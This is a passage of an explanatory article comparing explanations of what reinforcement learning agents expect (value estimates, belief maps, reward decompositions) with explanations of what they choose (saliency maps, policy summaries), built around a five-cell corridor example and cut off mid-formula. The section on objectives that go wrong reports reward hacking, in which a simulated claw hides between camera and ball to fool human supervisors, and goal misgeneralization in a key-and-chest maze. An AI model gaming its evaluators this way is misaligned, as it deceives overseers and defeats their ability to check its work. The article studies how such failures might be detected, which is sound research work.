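# Explaining what an agent expects versus explaining what it chooses

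## Reward, value estimate, world model and policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. Researchers have used this method to play chess and video games, control robots and, more recently, improve how language models reason and follow instructions. A trained agent is usually a large set of numerical weights, and its designers cannot tell what it is aiming at just by inspecting them.

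Many agents predict how much reward is to come, or what will happen next. Explaining what an agent expects means explaining those predictions. An explanation of what it chooses covers which action it takes and which features of the situation cause that action. Anyone checking whether an agent pursues what its designers wanted has to decide which kind of explanation to trust. Whether expectations reveal more than choices depends largely on how the agent's predictions connect to its actions, and agents differ a good deal in this. Expectations could be more revealing because a prediction of reward from the wrong thing might show up before the agent has done any harm.

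### A corridor of five cells

An agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Its possible actions are to step left or right, and a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. After each action it receives a number, called the reward. The reward is 10 for entering cell 5, which ends the episode (one complete run), and 0 for every other step. The state is the information about the situation on which the agent acts, which here is the cell number. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities of actions. After enough training, the policy here is to always step right.

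Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counted for less. In the notation of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from step t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The corridor has a discount of 0.9. One way to think of that figure is as a one-in-ten chance, at every step, that the run breaks off. With a discount of 0 only the very next reward would count, and cell 3 would be worth nothing.

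The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state if the agent follows its policy from there on. Stepping right from cell 4 gives a reward of 10 immediately, so V(4) = 10. The same reward comes one step later from cell 3, so V(3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and another step later from cell 2, so V(2) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Stepping right from cell 3 gives Q(3, right) = 9. Stepping left puts the agent in cell 2, and it then has to walk back, so Q(3, left) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

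| Cell | V | Q(right) | Q(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |

The environment supplies none of these figures; the agent has to learn estimates of them. A standard rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

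Here s′ is the next state and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose η = 1, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 5 several times. The first walk sets V(4) to 10 and leaves the rest at zero. The second sets V(3) to 9, the third sets V(2) to 8.1 and the fourth sets V(1) to 7.29. The estimate is thus a forecast based on the rewards the agent received in training. It also depends on how the agent acts, so V(3) would be 0 under a policy that always went left.

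To choose an action using V, the agent also needs a world model, which predicts the next state (and often the reward) from a state and an action. The value 9 for cell 3 doesn't show which way to step. If the model predicts that a step right leads to cell 4 and a step left to cell 2, the agent can compare the values of those cells, 10 and 8.1. With Q, the agent needs no model because the two numbers for cell 3 already rank the two actions.

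Suppose the reward moves from cell 5 to cell 1 and the trained agent is left unchanged. Entering cell 1 now gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while entering cell 5 still ends it but gives no reward. The agent's only input is the cell number, so its input in each cell is the same as before. In cell 3 it still predicts 9 and goes right, but it now receives 0. The outcome shows that the agent failed, and the choice shows that it went right. The predictions show that its estimates are still highest next to cell 5, where the reward used to be. A world model of the corridor's layout would still be accurate, because a step right from cell 3 still leads to cell 4.

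The prediction for cell 3 alone would not have been enough to show this. An agent trained from scratch in the changed corridor would also predict 9 there, because cell 3 is two steps from either end. The two agents' predictions differ only in the neighbouring cells, where the new agent has V(2) = 10 and V(4) = 8.1.

The two sorts of explanation can also overlap, because an explanation of an agent's choices may depend on what it expects. Explanations of choice are also called policy-level explanations, particularly when they cover the agent's behaviour as a whole. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) objected that existing methods explained one decision at a time, and proposed a graph of the entire policy. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow carries the probability of moving from one group to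 another. Their algorithm first groups states by the action taken, then splits any group in which some feature makes a large difference to V. In the corridor, it would first group cells 1 to 4 together, since the agent goes right in all of them, and then separate them by their values if the threshold were strict enough.

### How value relates to choice

In Q-learning, the agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The network takes in the last four frames and outputs an estimated Q for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows. The agent takes the action with the largest estimate, except for a share of random moves it makes to explore. It has no policy apart from this rule. In the corridor example,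 lowering Q(3, right) from 9 to 7 would make the agent turn left.

Only the order of the Q-values matters for the agent's choice, though. Adding 100 to every Q-value makes the forecast absurd but leaves the behaviour unchanged. The forecast may also be of something other than what a reader would assume. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so their network estimates a discounted tally of scoring events rather than the game's score.

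Actor-critic methods have two outputs, a policy from the actor and a value estimate from the critic. A widely used example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Training uses the critic to compute the advantage of each move, which is roughly the return the agent obtained minus the return the critic predicted. If the critic values cell 3 at 8 midway through training, a step right that ends in a return of 9 has an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely, while a step left that ends in a return of 7.29 has an advantage of −0.71 and becomes less likely. After training, the agent no longer uses the advantage, so it still walks right if the critic is deleted or V(3) is overwritten with −50. The actor and critic may share layers of one network, but the action still does not depend on the critic's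 output.

Training can work even when the critic is wrong. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that subtracting the critic's estimate from the return leaves the average direction of the policy's update unchanged, as long as the estimate does not depend on the action being evaluated. This is because the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1, so a push of the same size on every one of them cancels out. When training uses the full observed return, a poor critic therefore makes learning noisier but does not bias it. Many implementations also use the critic's later predictions to calculate the advantage, and then its errors do affect the policy. A competent actor can thus have a mistaken critic, and the two can end up following different goals, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an agent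 for the game CoinRun.

The critic may also use different information from the policy. In one experiment, Venkatraman and colleagues trained a language model to fill in Sudoku grids and gave the solved grid to the critic but not to the policy. The extra information helped training more on Sudoku than on any other task they tried. Anyone interpreting that critic would learn how promising a half-filled grid is given the solution, which the policy never had.

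Programs that search ahead use value estimates during play. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has one network with two outputs: a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the program simulates many continuations before each move, favouring branches with few visits so far, a high move probability and a high average value. The program then selects a move based on how many simulations went through each one. Changing the value estimate can therefore change the move, but the move probabilities also affect the choice, and training shifts those probabilities towards the results of earlier searches.

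AlphaZero searches using the rules of the game, which amount to a perfect world model. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn a model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero to predict reward, policy and value several steps ahead, but did not require its internal states to match the real state of the board or screen. Those internal states may therefore not show what the future board or screen will look like. The influence of the value estimate on MuZero's choices depends on the amount of search. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. With a single simulation, it chooses moves using only its policy network, and it still played well on Atari.

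Finally, there may be no value network at all, which is common in the training of language models. There the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward often comes only once, when the answer is complete. The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic, and the developers of a larger general-purpose model adopted it too, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The saving is considerable, since a critic is typically as large as the policy model itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer the advantage

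A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The group mean is a rough estimate of the prompt's value, but it is calculated from finished answers, and training does not produce a separate output that predicts reward.

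Critics may be returning to language model training. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) matched or beat a group-based method on mathematical reasoning while sampling one answer per prompt, compared with the group method's sixteen. Qi and colleagues discard the critic after training, so they can show it the reference answer, but the model people then use has no critic.

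### Objectives that go wrong

A misaligned objective is a goal an agent pursues that conflicts with what people want from it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a planner with two learned parts: a transition model that predicts the next state and a reward model that scores it. If the reward model has a systematic bias, improving the transition model can make the outcome worse, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

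Goal misgeneralization can produce such an objective. The training reward is correct but correlates with something else, and in new situations the agent competently pursues that proxy goal instead. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests in which the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, even though half of them were useless. The corridor with the moved reward is a simpler version of the same failure, except that the corridor agent could not detect the change.

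Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the reward or in the judgment of whoever assigns it. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it.

Training reward distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, because a reward-hacking agent scores high on it and an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores low. So a critic that predicted high reward for the claw in front of the camera would be correct, whereas the prediction of 9 in the changed corridor is wrong.

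### The claim and its four premises

The claim to be tested is that explanations of expectation reveal misaligned objectives, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization more reliably than explanations of choice do. It needs four premises:

1. Value estimates carry information about the objective.
2. Choices alone leave several objectives open.
3. The estimate that someone reads out is the one that produces the choice.
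4. A human reader can recover the objective from the readout.

The corridor lends some support to premises 1 and 2. With the reward back at cell 5, compare the first agent with a second one trained under a different scheme, which gives 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. Reaching cell 5 ends the second agent's episode but adds no further reward. The best policy for both agents is to go right in every cell, so a full record of their choices cannot distinguish them, but their values can. The first agent's V rises from 7.29 in cell 1 to 10 in cell 4, while the second's falls from 3.44 to 1 because fewer rewarded steps remain. Langosco and colleagues make the more general point that several reward functions can produce much the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. Premise 2 is weaker than it may look, however, since a well-chosen new situation can reveal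 the difference in the agents' choices too. And premise 1 is only that the values contain some information; it is harder to establish how far one can work back from them to the reward.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the agent's design. It holds by construction for the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues, and in part for AlphaZero and MuZero. PPO does not guarantee that it holds after training. A model trained with GRPO has no separate value estimate, so an investigator would first have to find one inside the policy and then show that the policy uses it.

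Premise 4 is about how people interpret the values. In a corridor of five cells, anyone can see the values rise to the right. But an Atari network outputs up to 18 numbers for each decision, and none of them identifies the object on the screen that the reward comes from. The reader has to decide which object it is. Someone who already believes that the agent in the maze is seeking chests could take a high value beside a chest as confirmation, even though a key in the next square raised it.

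## What a value estimate reveals and what it hides

Two agents in the corridor can make the same choices and still have different value estimates. Anyone who has those estimates, and who knows which state follows from each action, can also calculate the reward that the agent acts as if it expects. Temporal-difference learning corrects V(s) by a multiple of r + γ V(s′) − V(s), and it settles once that correction averages zero. Setting the correction to zero gives the reward for each step on the policy's path:

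r = V(s) − γ V(s′)

The step from cell 3 to cell 4 comes to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The episode ends in cell 5, so its value is 0 and the step into it comes to 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10. These are the rewards of the original corridor. The calculation gives the same results after the reward has moved to cell 1, so it shows that the agent is wrong about the step into cell 5, where the reward is now 0.

The formula also distinguishes the two agents that behave identically. For the agent that earned 1 for each step right, it gives 1 for each of those steps. The step from cell 3, for example, gives 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1. Q-values extend the method to actions an agent never takes, with r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, ·). For the other agent, stepping left from cell 3 gives 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0, so it expects no reward for that step either. In the corridor, premise 1 (that value estimates carry information about the objective)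 therefore holds in a strong form.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The formula requires the discount factor and the transitions used in training. With a discount factor of 1, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 would come to 9 − 10 = −1, wrongly suggesting that the agent expects a penalty for walking. In the changed corridor, cell 1 ends the episode. An investigator who therefore gave cell 1 a value of 0 would get Q(2, left) − 0 = 6.56 for the step left from cell 2, which looks like an expected reward for entering cell 1. But the agent learned that 6.56 when it could still walk on from cell 1 to cell 5.

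The formula can also give the wrong reward when transitions are random. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to state B, worth 10, or state C, worth 0, with no reward on the way and no discount. Then V(A) = 5. On a run that reaches B, the formula gives 5 − 10 = −5, which wrongly suggests that the agent expected a penalty for getting there. Only the average over both outcomes gives the correct reward of 0.

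The formula returns a number even when the estimates are wrong. If the agent valued cell 3 at 8 instead of 9, the step into that cell would appear to have a reward of 8.1 − 7.2 = 0.9, and the step out of it would appear to have a reward of −1. This single error produces two rewards that do not exist, and nothing in the output marks them as errors.

Even with perfect estimates, the formula can only return the reward used in training, which may include extra rewards the designers added to speed up learning (reward shaping). In goal misgeneralization, the training reward was correct, so accurate values in the training situations would give back the intended objective and reveal no problem. A proxy goal shows up only when the agent carries its estimates into a new situation, as it did when the reward moved. The formula also assigns rewards to states, not to the objects in them. If a coin had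 always been in cell 5, an implied reward of 10 for entering that cell would not show whether the estimate depended on the coin or the location.

### Two futures with the same value

A correct value says little about how the agent expects to earn it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) give a small example in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. The agent starts in state s0, where action a0 leads to s1 and action a1 leads to s2, with no reward so far. In s1, choosing a0 pays 2 and choosing a1 pays 1. In s2 it is the other way round. There is no discount, so the best return is 2 whichever way the agent goes first:

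| State | Q(a0) | Q(a1) |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 2 |
| s1 | 2 | 1 |
| s2 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that breaks ties arbitrarily may settle on either route, and V(s0) = 2 in both cases. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. They prove that if a problem has several optimal policies, no method applied after training can recover the agent's expected future from its values.

The proof consists of this example, which depends on two conditions: optimal policies are tied, and the investigator has only the values. Someone who also knows the transitions can trace what follows each action. Action a0 leads to s1, where the agent will choose a0 again because 2 is more than 1. They still wouldn't know how the agent breaks the tie in s0, but if it always does so the same way, watching it once would show how. The theorem does rule out training a model to predict an agent's future from the values of earlier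 agents. But Yau and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have proved no post-hoc method could produce such explanations, which is too strong if the investigator can run the agent or has a model of its environment.

The ambiguity is also more about routes than rewards. When the transitions are known, the formula for r gives 2 for a0 in s1 and 1 for a1, whichever route the agent prefers. So the theorem limits what a value can show about the events the agent expects along the way, but the reward can still be recovered.

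### Belief maps

Simulating the agent forwards may not reveal those events, because it shows what would happen in the simulator. The agent may have learned something else, for instance if it trained on a small or unrepresentative set of experiences. Yau and colleagues instead keep a second record during training, which they call a belief map.

For each state and action, the map H(s, a) is a table of expected future visits to every state–action pair, with later visits counted for less. The agent updates it whenever it updates Q. In Q-learning the two rules are

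Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

where a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the pair just visited and 0 everywhere else. The rules are the same except that H adds up visits and Q adds up rewards.

In the corridor, the finished map for going right from cell 3 has a 1 for "cell 3, right", a 0.9 for "cell 4, right" and zeros elsewhere. Let R be a table of the rewards, with 10 for "cell 4, right" and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is Q(3, right). The map for going left from cell 3 contains a detour through cell 2, so the visit to "cell 4, right" comes two steps later and counts only 0.729. The sum is 7.29, again equal to Q. In general,

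H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a)

This identity holds throughout training if both tables start at zero, because both sides are then zero at the start and every update preserves the identity. Multiplying the update rule for H by R replaces the new visit with the reward r and, if the identity already holds for the next state, replaces γ H(s′, a*) with γ Q(s′, a*). The result is the update rule for Q.

If Q(3, left) started at 5 and its map at zero, the two would disagree by 5. Each update multiplies the disagreement by 1 − η, as long as the tables agree about the next state. A state-action pair that the agent never tries gets no updates and keeps the full error. Deep networks start from random weights, so they don't meet the argument's first requirement, that Q and its map H agree at the start. Q and H are also separate networks, and nothing forces their updates to match. Yau and colleagues acknowledge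 that with deep networks the map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

The identity is a weak check on the map because it tests only the entries where R is non-zero. The corridor has one such entry, so any map with 0.9 there would pass for Q(3, right), even if it also listed visits to cells the agent never enters. For tables, the visits are still trustworthy because H is learned from the same experience and by the same rule as Q. With deep networks, a good numerical match on the rewarded states would not show that the map is right about the others.

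In the blackjack experiment, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. In one position, the player's cards add up to 7 and the dealer shows a 5. The weaker agent's map gives too much weight to going bust among the outcomes of taking a card, and this agent stops drawing too early. Its Q-values would show that it rates drawing lower than the good agent does, but not whether it had the wrong reward or the wrong forecast. The map adds evidence that the forecast is wrong.

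In a taxi-driving game, subtracting a trained agent's map for the second-best action from its map for the best one revealed two equally good routes, a case of value ambiguity. In another position, the same comparison showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

These maps grow quickly. Yau and colleagues divided the cart-pole task, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, into 162 states with two actions each. That makes 324 state–action pairs, so a complete set of maps has 324 × 324 = 104,976 entries. Yau and colleagues say the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. The agent also doesn't consult the map when it acts. If the agent uses a table, the map is still tied exactly to its choices, because the map adds up to the Q-values the agent uses to choose. If the agent uses a deep network, the map is a second network's forecast of what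 the first will do.

### Value by source and by time

A value can also be split up without listing every future state. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. A drone can fly up towards a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95.

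| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3.26 | 3.52 |
| Part from coins | 0 | 3.52 |
| Part from the chest | 3.26 | 0 |
| Parts by time step | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 |

The two Q-values are close, and by themselves they do not show that the drone is choosing between one large, late reward and several small, early ones.

Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed the split by source in a 2019 workshop paper on reward decomposition. The designers divide the reward into named components, and the agent learns a separate value for each. These values add up to the ordinary Q-value, so together they account for the whole preference. The drone goes down because the coins add 3.52, more than the 3.26 that the chest it gives up would have added.

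Splitting a critic by reward source helps show which of several known rewards dominates a decision, but the designers choose the labels. In the maze with keys and chests, only chests give reward, so the critic would have a single component, "chests". The high value of a square next to a useless key would appear under that label, and the split could not identify keys as the proxy goal.

Towers and colleagues proposed splitting the value estimate by time. Their network outputs the expected reward for each of the next N steps and one number for all reward after that, and the agent chooses the action with the largest total. Training pushes the reward expected two steps from now to match the reward expected one step from the next state, after discounting. The network has to learn each output separately. When Towers and colleagues trained it only on the total, the individual outputs did not converge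 to the right values.

They retrained existing Atari agents in this way. In one set of runs, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout (the originals scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman (2,433), and training was about 10 per cent slower. In a Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. It predicted the first two sharply, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread its forecasts of later ones over several steps. In Breakout, the ball most influenced the reward predicted for the next step, while the bricks mattered more for the reward predicted 40 steps ahead. In Seaquest, the agent expected a reward immediately if it fired and slightly later if it waited, after which its forecasts for the two actions were the same again.

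The retrained agent acts on the sum of these forecasts, so they do produce its choices. But it is a new network, and although its Q-values are close to the original agent's, two agents with the same totals could expect the rewards at different times. Splitting the forecasts by time also doesn't show where the reward comes from. If a pile of four coins replaced the chest, the drone's forecasts would not change. Only experiments with readers can settle whether people draw the right conclusions from such displays.

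### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many explanations of agents assign credit to features of the situation, but it's easy to lose track of what the credit is for. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcomes (the return it actually gets) and predictions (an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer).

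The framework uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. A player's share is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the features. With only two of them, direction and distance, the share of direction is

½ [(result with direction − result with neither) + (result with both − result with distance)]

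Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. The reward is -1 for each turn and 10 for reaching the destination, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination, by a route of the same length, but turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map.

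When a feature is missing, Beechey and colleagues average over the states the agent visits that match the features still known. Either feature alone identifies the junction. With neither, the vehicle turns at random, and the best estimate of its return is the average, 8.5.

| Junction and feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: direction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First: distance | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
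| Second: direction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| Second: distance | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes a right turn more likely. It does not affect the return, because both routes are equally long, but it lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the vehicle still has further to go. The −0.25 therefore does not mean that the arrow was leading the vehicle astray.

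A similar reversal occurs in Mastermind with two-letter codes. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue helps the agent choose its next guess and improves its return, but the clue lowers the predicted return because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

An explanation of a prediction can also be empty. Beechey and colleagues consider an optimal noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is 0 in every position, and no square gets any credit for the prediction. In one position where the agent must block a line or lose, however, credit for the outcome goes mainly to the opponent's two marks on that line. The formula for recovering reward from V also returns 0 for every move, as it would if the game had no rewards. Q-values would help because they also cover the moves that lose.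 So premise 1 can fail for V even when the estimates are perfect.

The numbers in the table also depend on how missing features are filled in. Distance gets 0.25 credit for the first right turn even if the vehicle never reads it, because distance and direction are correlated on the signs. If we instead specify that the vehicle guesses whenever it cannot see the direction, direction gets 0.5 and distance gets nothing. Filling in missing features independently of the known ones also gives unused features no credit, but the method then has to evaluate signs that do not exist, such as one pointing right with 2 miles to go. An attribution can therefore highlight something that is only correlated with the cause of a choice or forecast, such as a proxy goal.

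### How accurate critics are

The corridor agent's estimates were exactly right for its training environment, but critics in practice are often far off. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured this in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, using PPO and a related method on simulated robots. For a two-legged walker, the value network closely matched its training target, even on unseen data, but its estimates were about 50 per cent off the true returns.

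A value network can closely match its training target and still be far from the true value, because many implementations build the target partly from the network's own earlier estimates. Suppose a state is worth 9, the network predicts 6, and its target is 6.3. The error is 5 per cent against the target and 33 per cent against the true value. Even inaccurate value networks were useful in the study by Ilyas and colleagues, where agents without one earned almost ten times less reward. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) also describes value networks that fit actual returns poorly. Marchesini and Amato searched among slightly altered copies of the network for a better fit, and the resulting policies earned more reward.

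The same problem affects a common measure of critic quality. Explained variance is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its target, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting a constant. Qi and colleagues trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems. With a target that contained the critic's earlier estimates, explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. Ordinary critics also predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, although the reward was always 0 or 1. Limiting the output to that range and using the final reward as the target made training more stable. Reports of a critic's explained variance should therefore also state the target.

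Value estimates vary in how well they predict actual returns. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that, on 100 held-out customer-service conversations, a conventional critic explained 0.41 of the variance in returns for retail, the area it trained on, and 0.28 for airlines, which it had not trained on. The critic's design also matters. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), critics that generate text gained more from larger models than conventional critics did when both were fitted to the same fixed value function.

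A value estimate may fit well overall but be of little use for comparing actions. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics. Across their tasks, critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. They took the true value of a partial solution to be the share of correct answers when the model completed it 256 times. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of that value. But when used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can score well overall by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it compare next steps on the same problem.

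Errors also depend on the distance to the outcome. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) examined critics for language-model agents in a text-based household simulation and a simulated online shop. They tried alternative actions from the same point and checked whether the critic ranked them correctly. Its rankings were most accurate near the end of a task and approached chance far from it. Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite trend in mathematics, where the critic's errors grew as the solution went on. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. There seems to be no general rule about where in an episode to trust a critic's estimates.

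The size of the difference between two estimates is a better guide. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a PPO agent in the same household simulation, where the value of a state is the probability of completing the task. Across 195 pairs of actions, the critic ranked 57 per cent correctly. It ranked 53 per cent correctly in the half with the smaller differences and 71 per cent in the quarter with the largest. Of the 12 pairs in which one action always led to success and the other never did, the critic got 11 right. They ran only three continuations per action, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from chance in the test. The typical difference between the critic's two estimates was 0.008. Recovering a reward also depends on differences between neighbouring estimates, so most of the small rewards implied by a critic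 like this would be noise.

Even so, the critic's estimates contained information that the policy did not use. Gao and colleagues generated four actions from the policy at each step. Taking the most frequent action completed 56.9 per cent of tasks, while taking the one whose next state had the highest critic estimate completed 70.4 per cent. Only a small part of the gain came from identifying actions that finished the task immediately. They then trained the policy on preferences derived from the critic and a learned world model, without any further reward, and its success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1 to 65.3 per cent. Before that training, the critic's estimates were informative about which actions would succeed but a poor guide to which actions the policy would take.

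## What choices reveal about goals and beliefs

Explanations of choice start from the actions an agent takes, so a critic that the policy ignores cannot distort them. But choices alone leave several objectives possible (Premise 2), as the two corridor agents with different rewards illustrated. Whether this matters for safety depends on which objectives remain possible and whether watching the agent in more situations would rule some out.

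### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap over the input that shows which regions most affect the agent's output. Some methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others blur or cover part of the image and measure the effect. The output is usually the chosen action, but the same methods also work for a value estimate.

Researchers often used to draw conclusions from saliency maps without testing them further. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers that made 46 claims about what an agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

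Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to look for tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the bricks. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not restore the pattern.

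In the maze game Amidar, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. They also found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency over 1,000 frames, although nearby enemies had seemed more salient than distant ones. Moving the enemies had almost no effect.

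They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them. The Breakout test compared heatmaps, not the agent's shots, so it doesn't establish where the agent aims. Some of the Breakout highlighting showed influence on the value estimate, so the warning also applies to explanations of what the agent expects.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tried to make saliency maps more dependable. They add up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the paddle, over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They follow these totals through training, compare agents that differ in one respect, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the totals must come from the network, not from an object's size or colour. The method exposed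 unintended strategies that the reward had encouraged, and agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses. Beylier and colleagues still use behavioural tests because the totals alone cannot show that the policy uses a feature.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network, which makes any explanation hard to check. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) therefore rebuilds the Atari console as a program on which gradient-based methods can run. It reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games exactly. Researchers can test an explanation method on this complex machine because they know completely how it works. They don't have the same knowledge of an agent playing on it, so a method could pass this test and still fail on a trained network.

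Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose one agent is trained to catch balls and another to avoid them. On the same screen, both step right, the first to catch the middle ball and the second to escape the left one. Yang and colleagues argue that a method which looks for the features needed to reproduce the action would explain both agents identically. But the explanations could differ, because two networks can choose the same action based on different pixels.

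Their alternative learns a mask over the screen that preserves the agent's reward instead of its action. This avoids highlighting details that change the action slightly without affecting the result, such as those that make a car swerve by 0.15 instead of 0.12. However, the reward comes from the environment. An agent that pursues a proxy goal and earns no reward could still earn none with most of the screen masked, so the mask might hide whatever the agent was pursuing.

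### Copies and summaries of a policy

Another approach is to train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent and then explain the model. Researchers often judge the copy by its fidelity, or how closely its output matches the agent's. Maier and colleagues object that fidelity only measures agreement with another black box. Suppose a coin always lies in cell 5 of the corridor. The rules "go right" and "go towards the coin" both copy the agent with perfect fidelity, and they differ only when someone moves the coin.

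Summaries of behaviour, such as the graph that Topin and Veloso build from groups of similar states, cover more than one decision. Other summaries show a few moments, such as those with the largest gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. In the corridor, that gap grows from 0.73 in cell 1 to 1.9 in cell 4, so the summary would show the last step before the reward. This selection depends on the agent's expectations, although the reader sees only its choices.

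### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour and the known transitions, but it cannot give a unique answer. For example, doubling every reward doubles every Q-value and leaves their order unchanged.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change with the same effect. It adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

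F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

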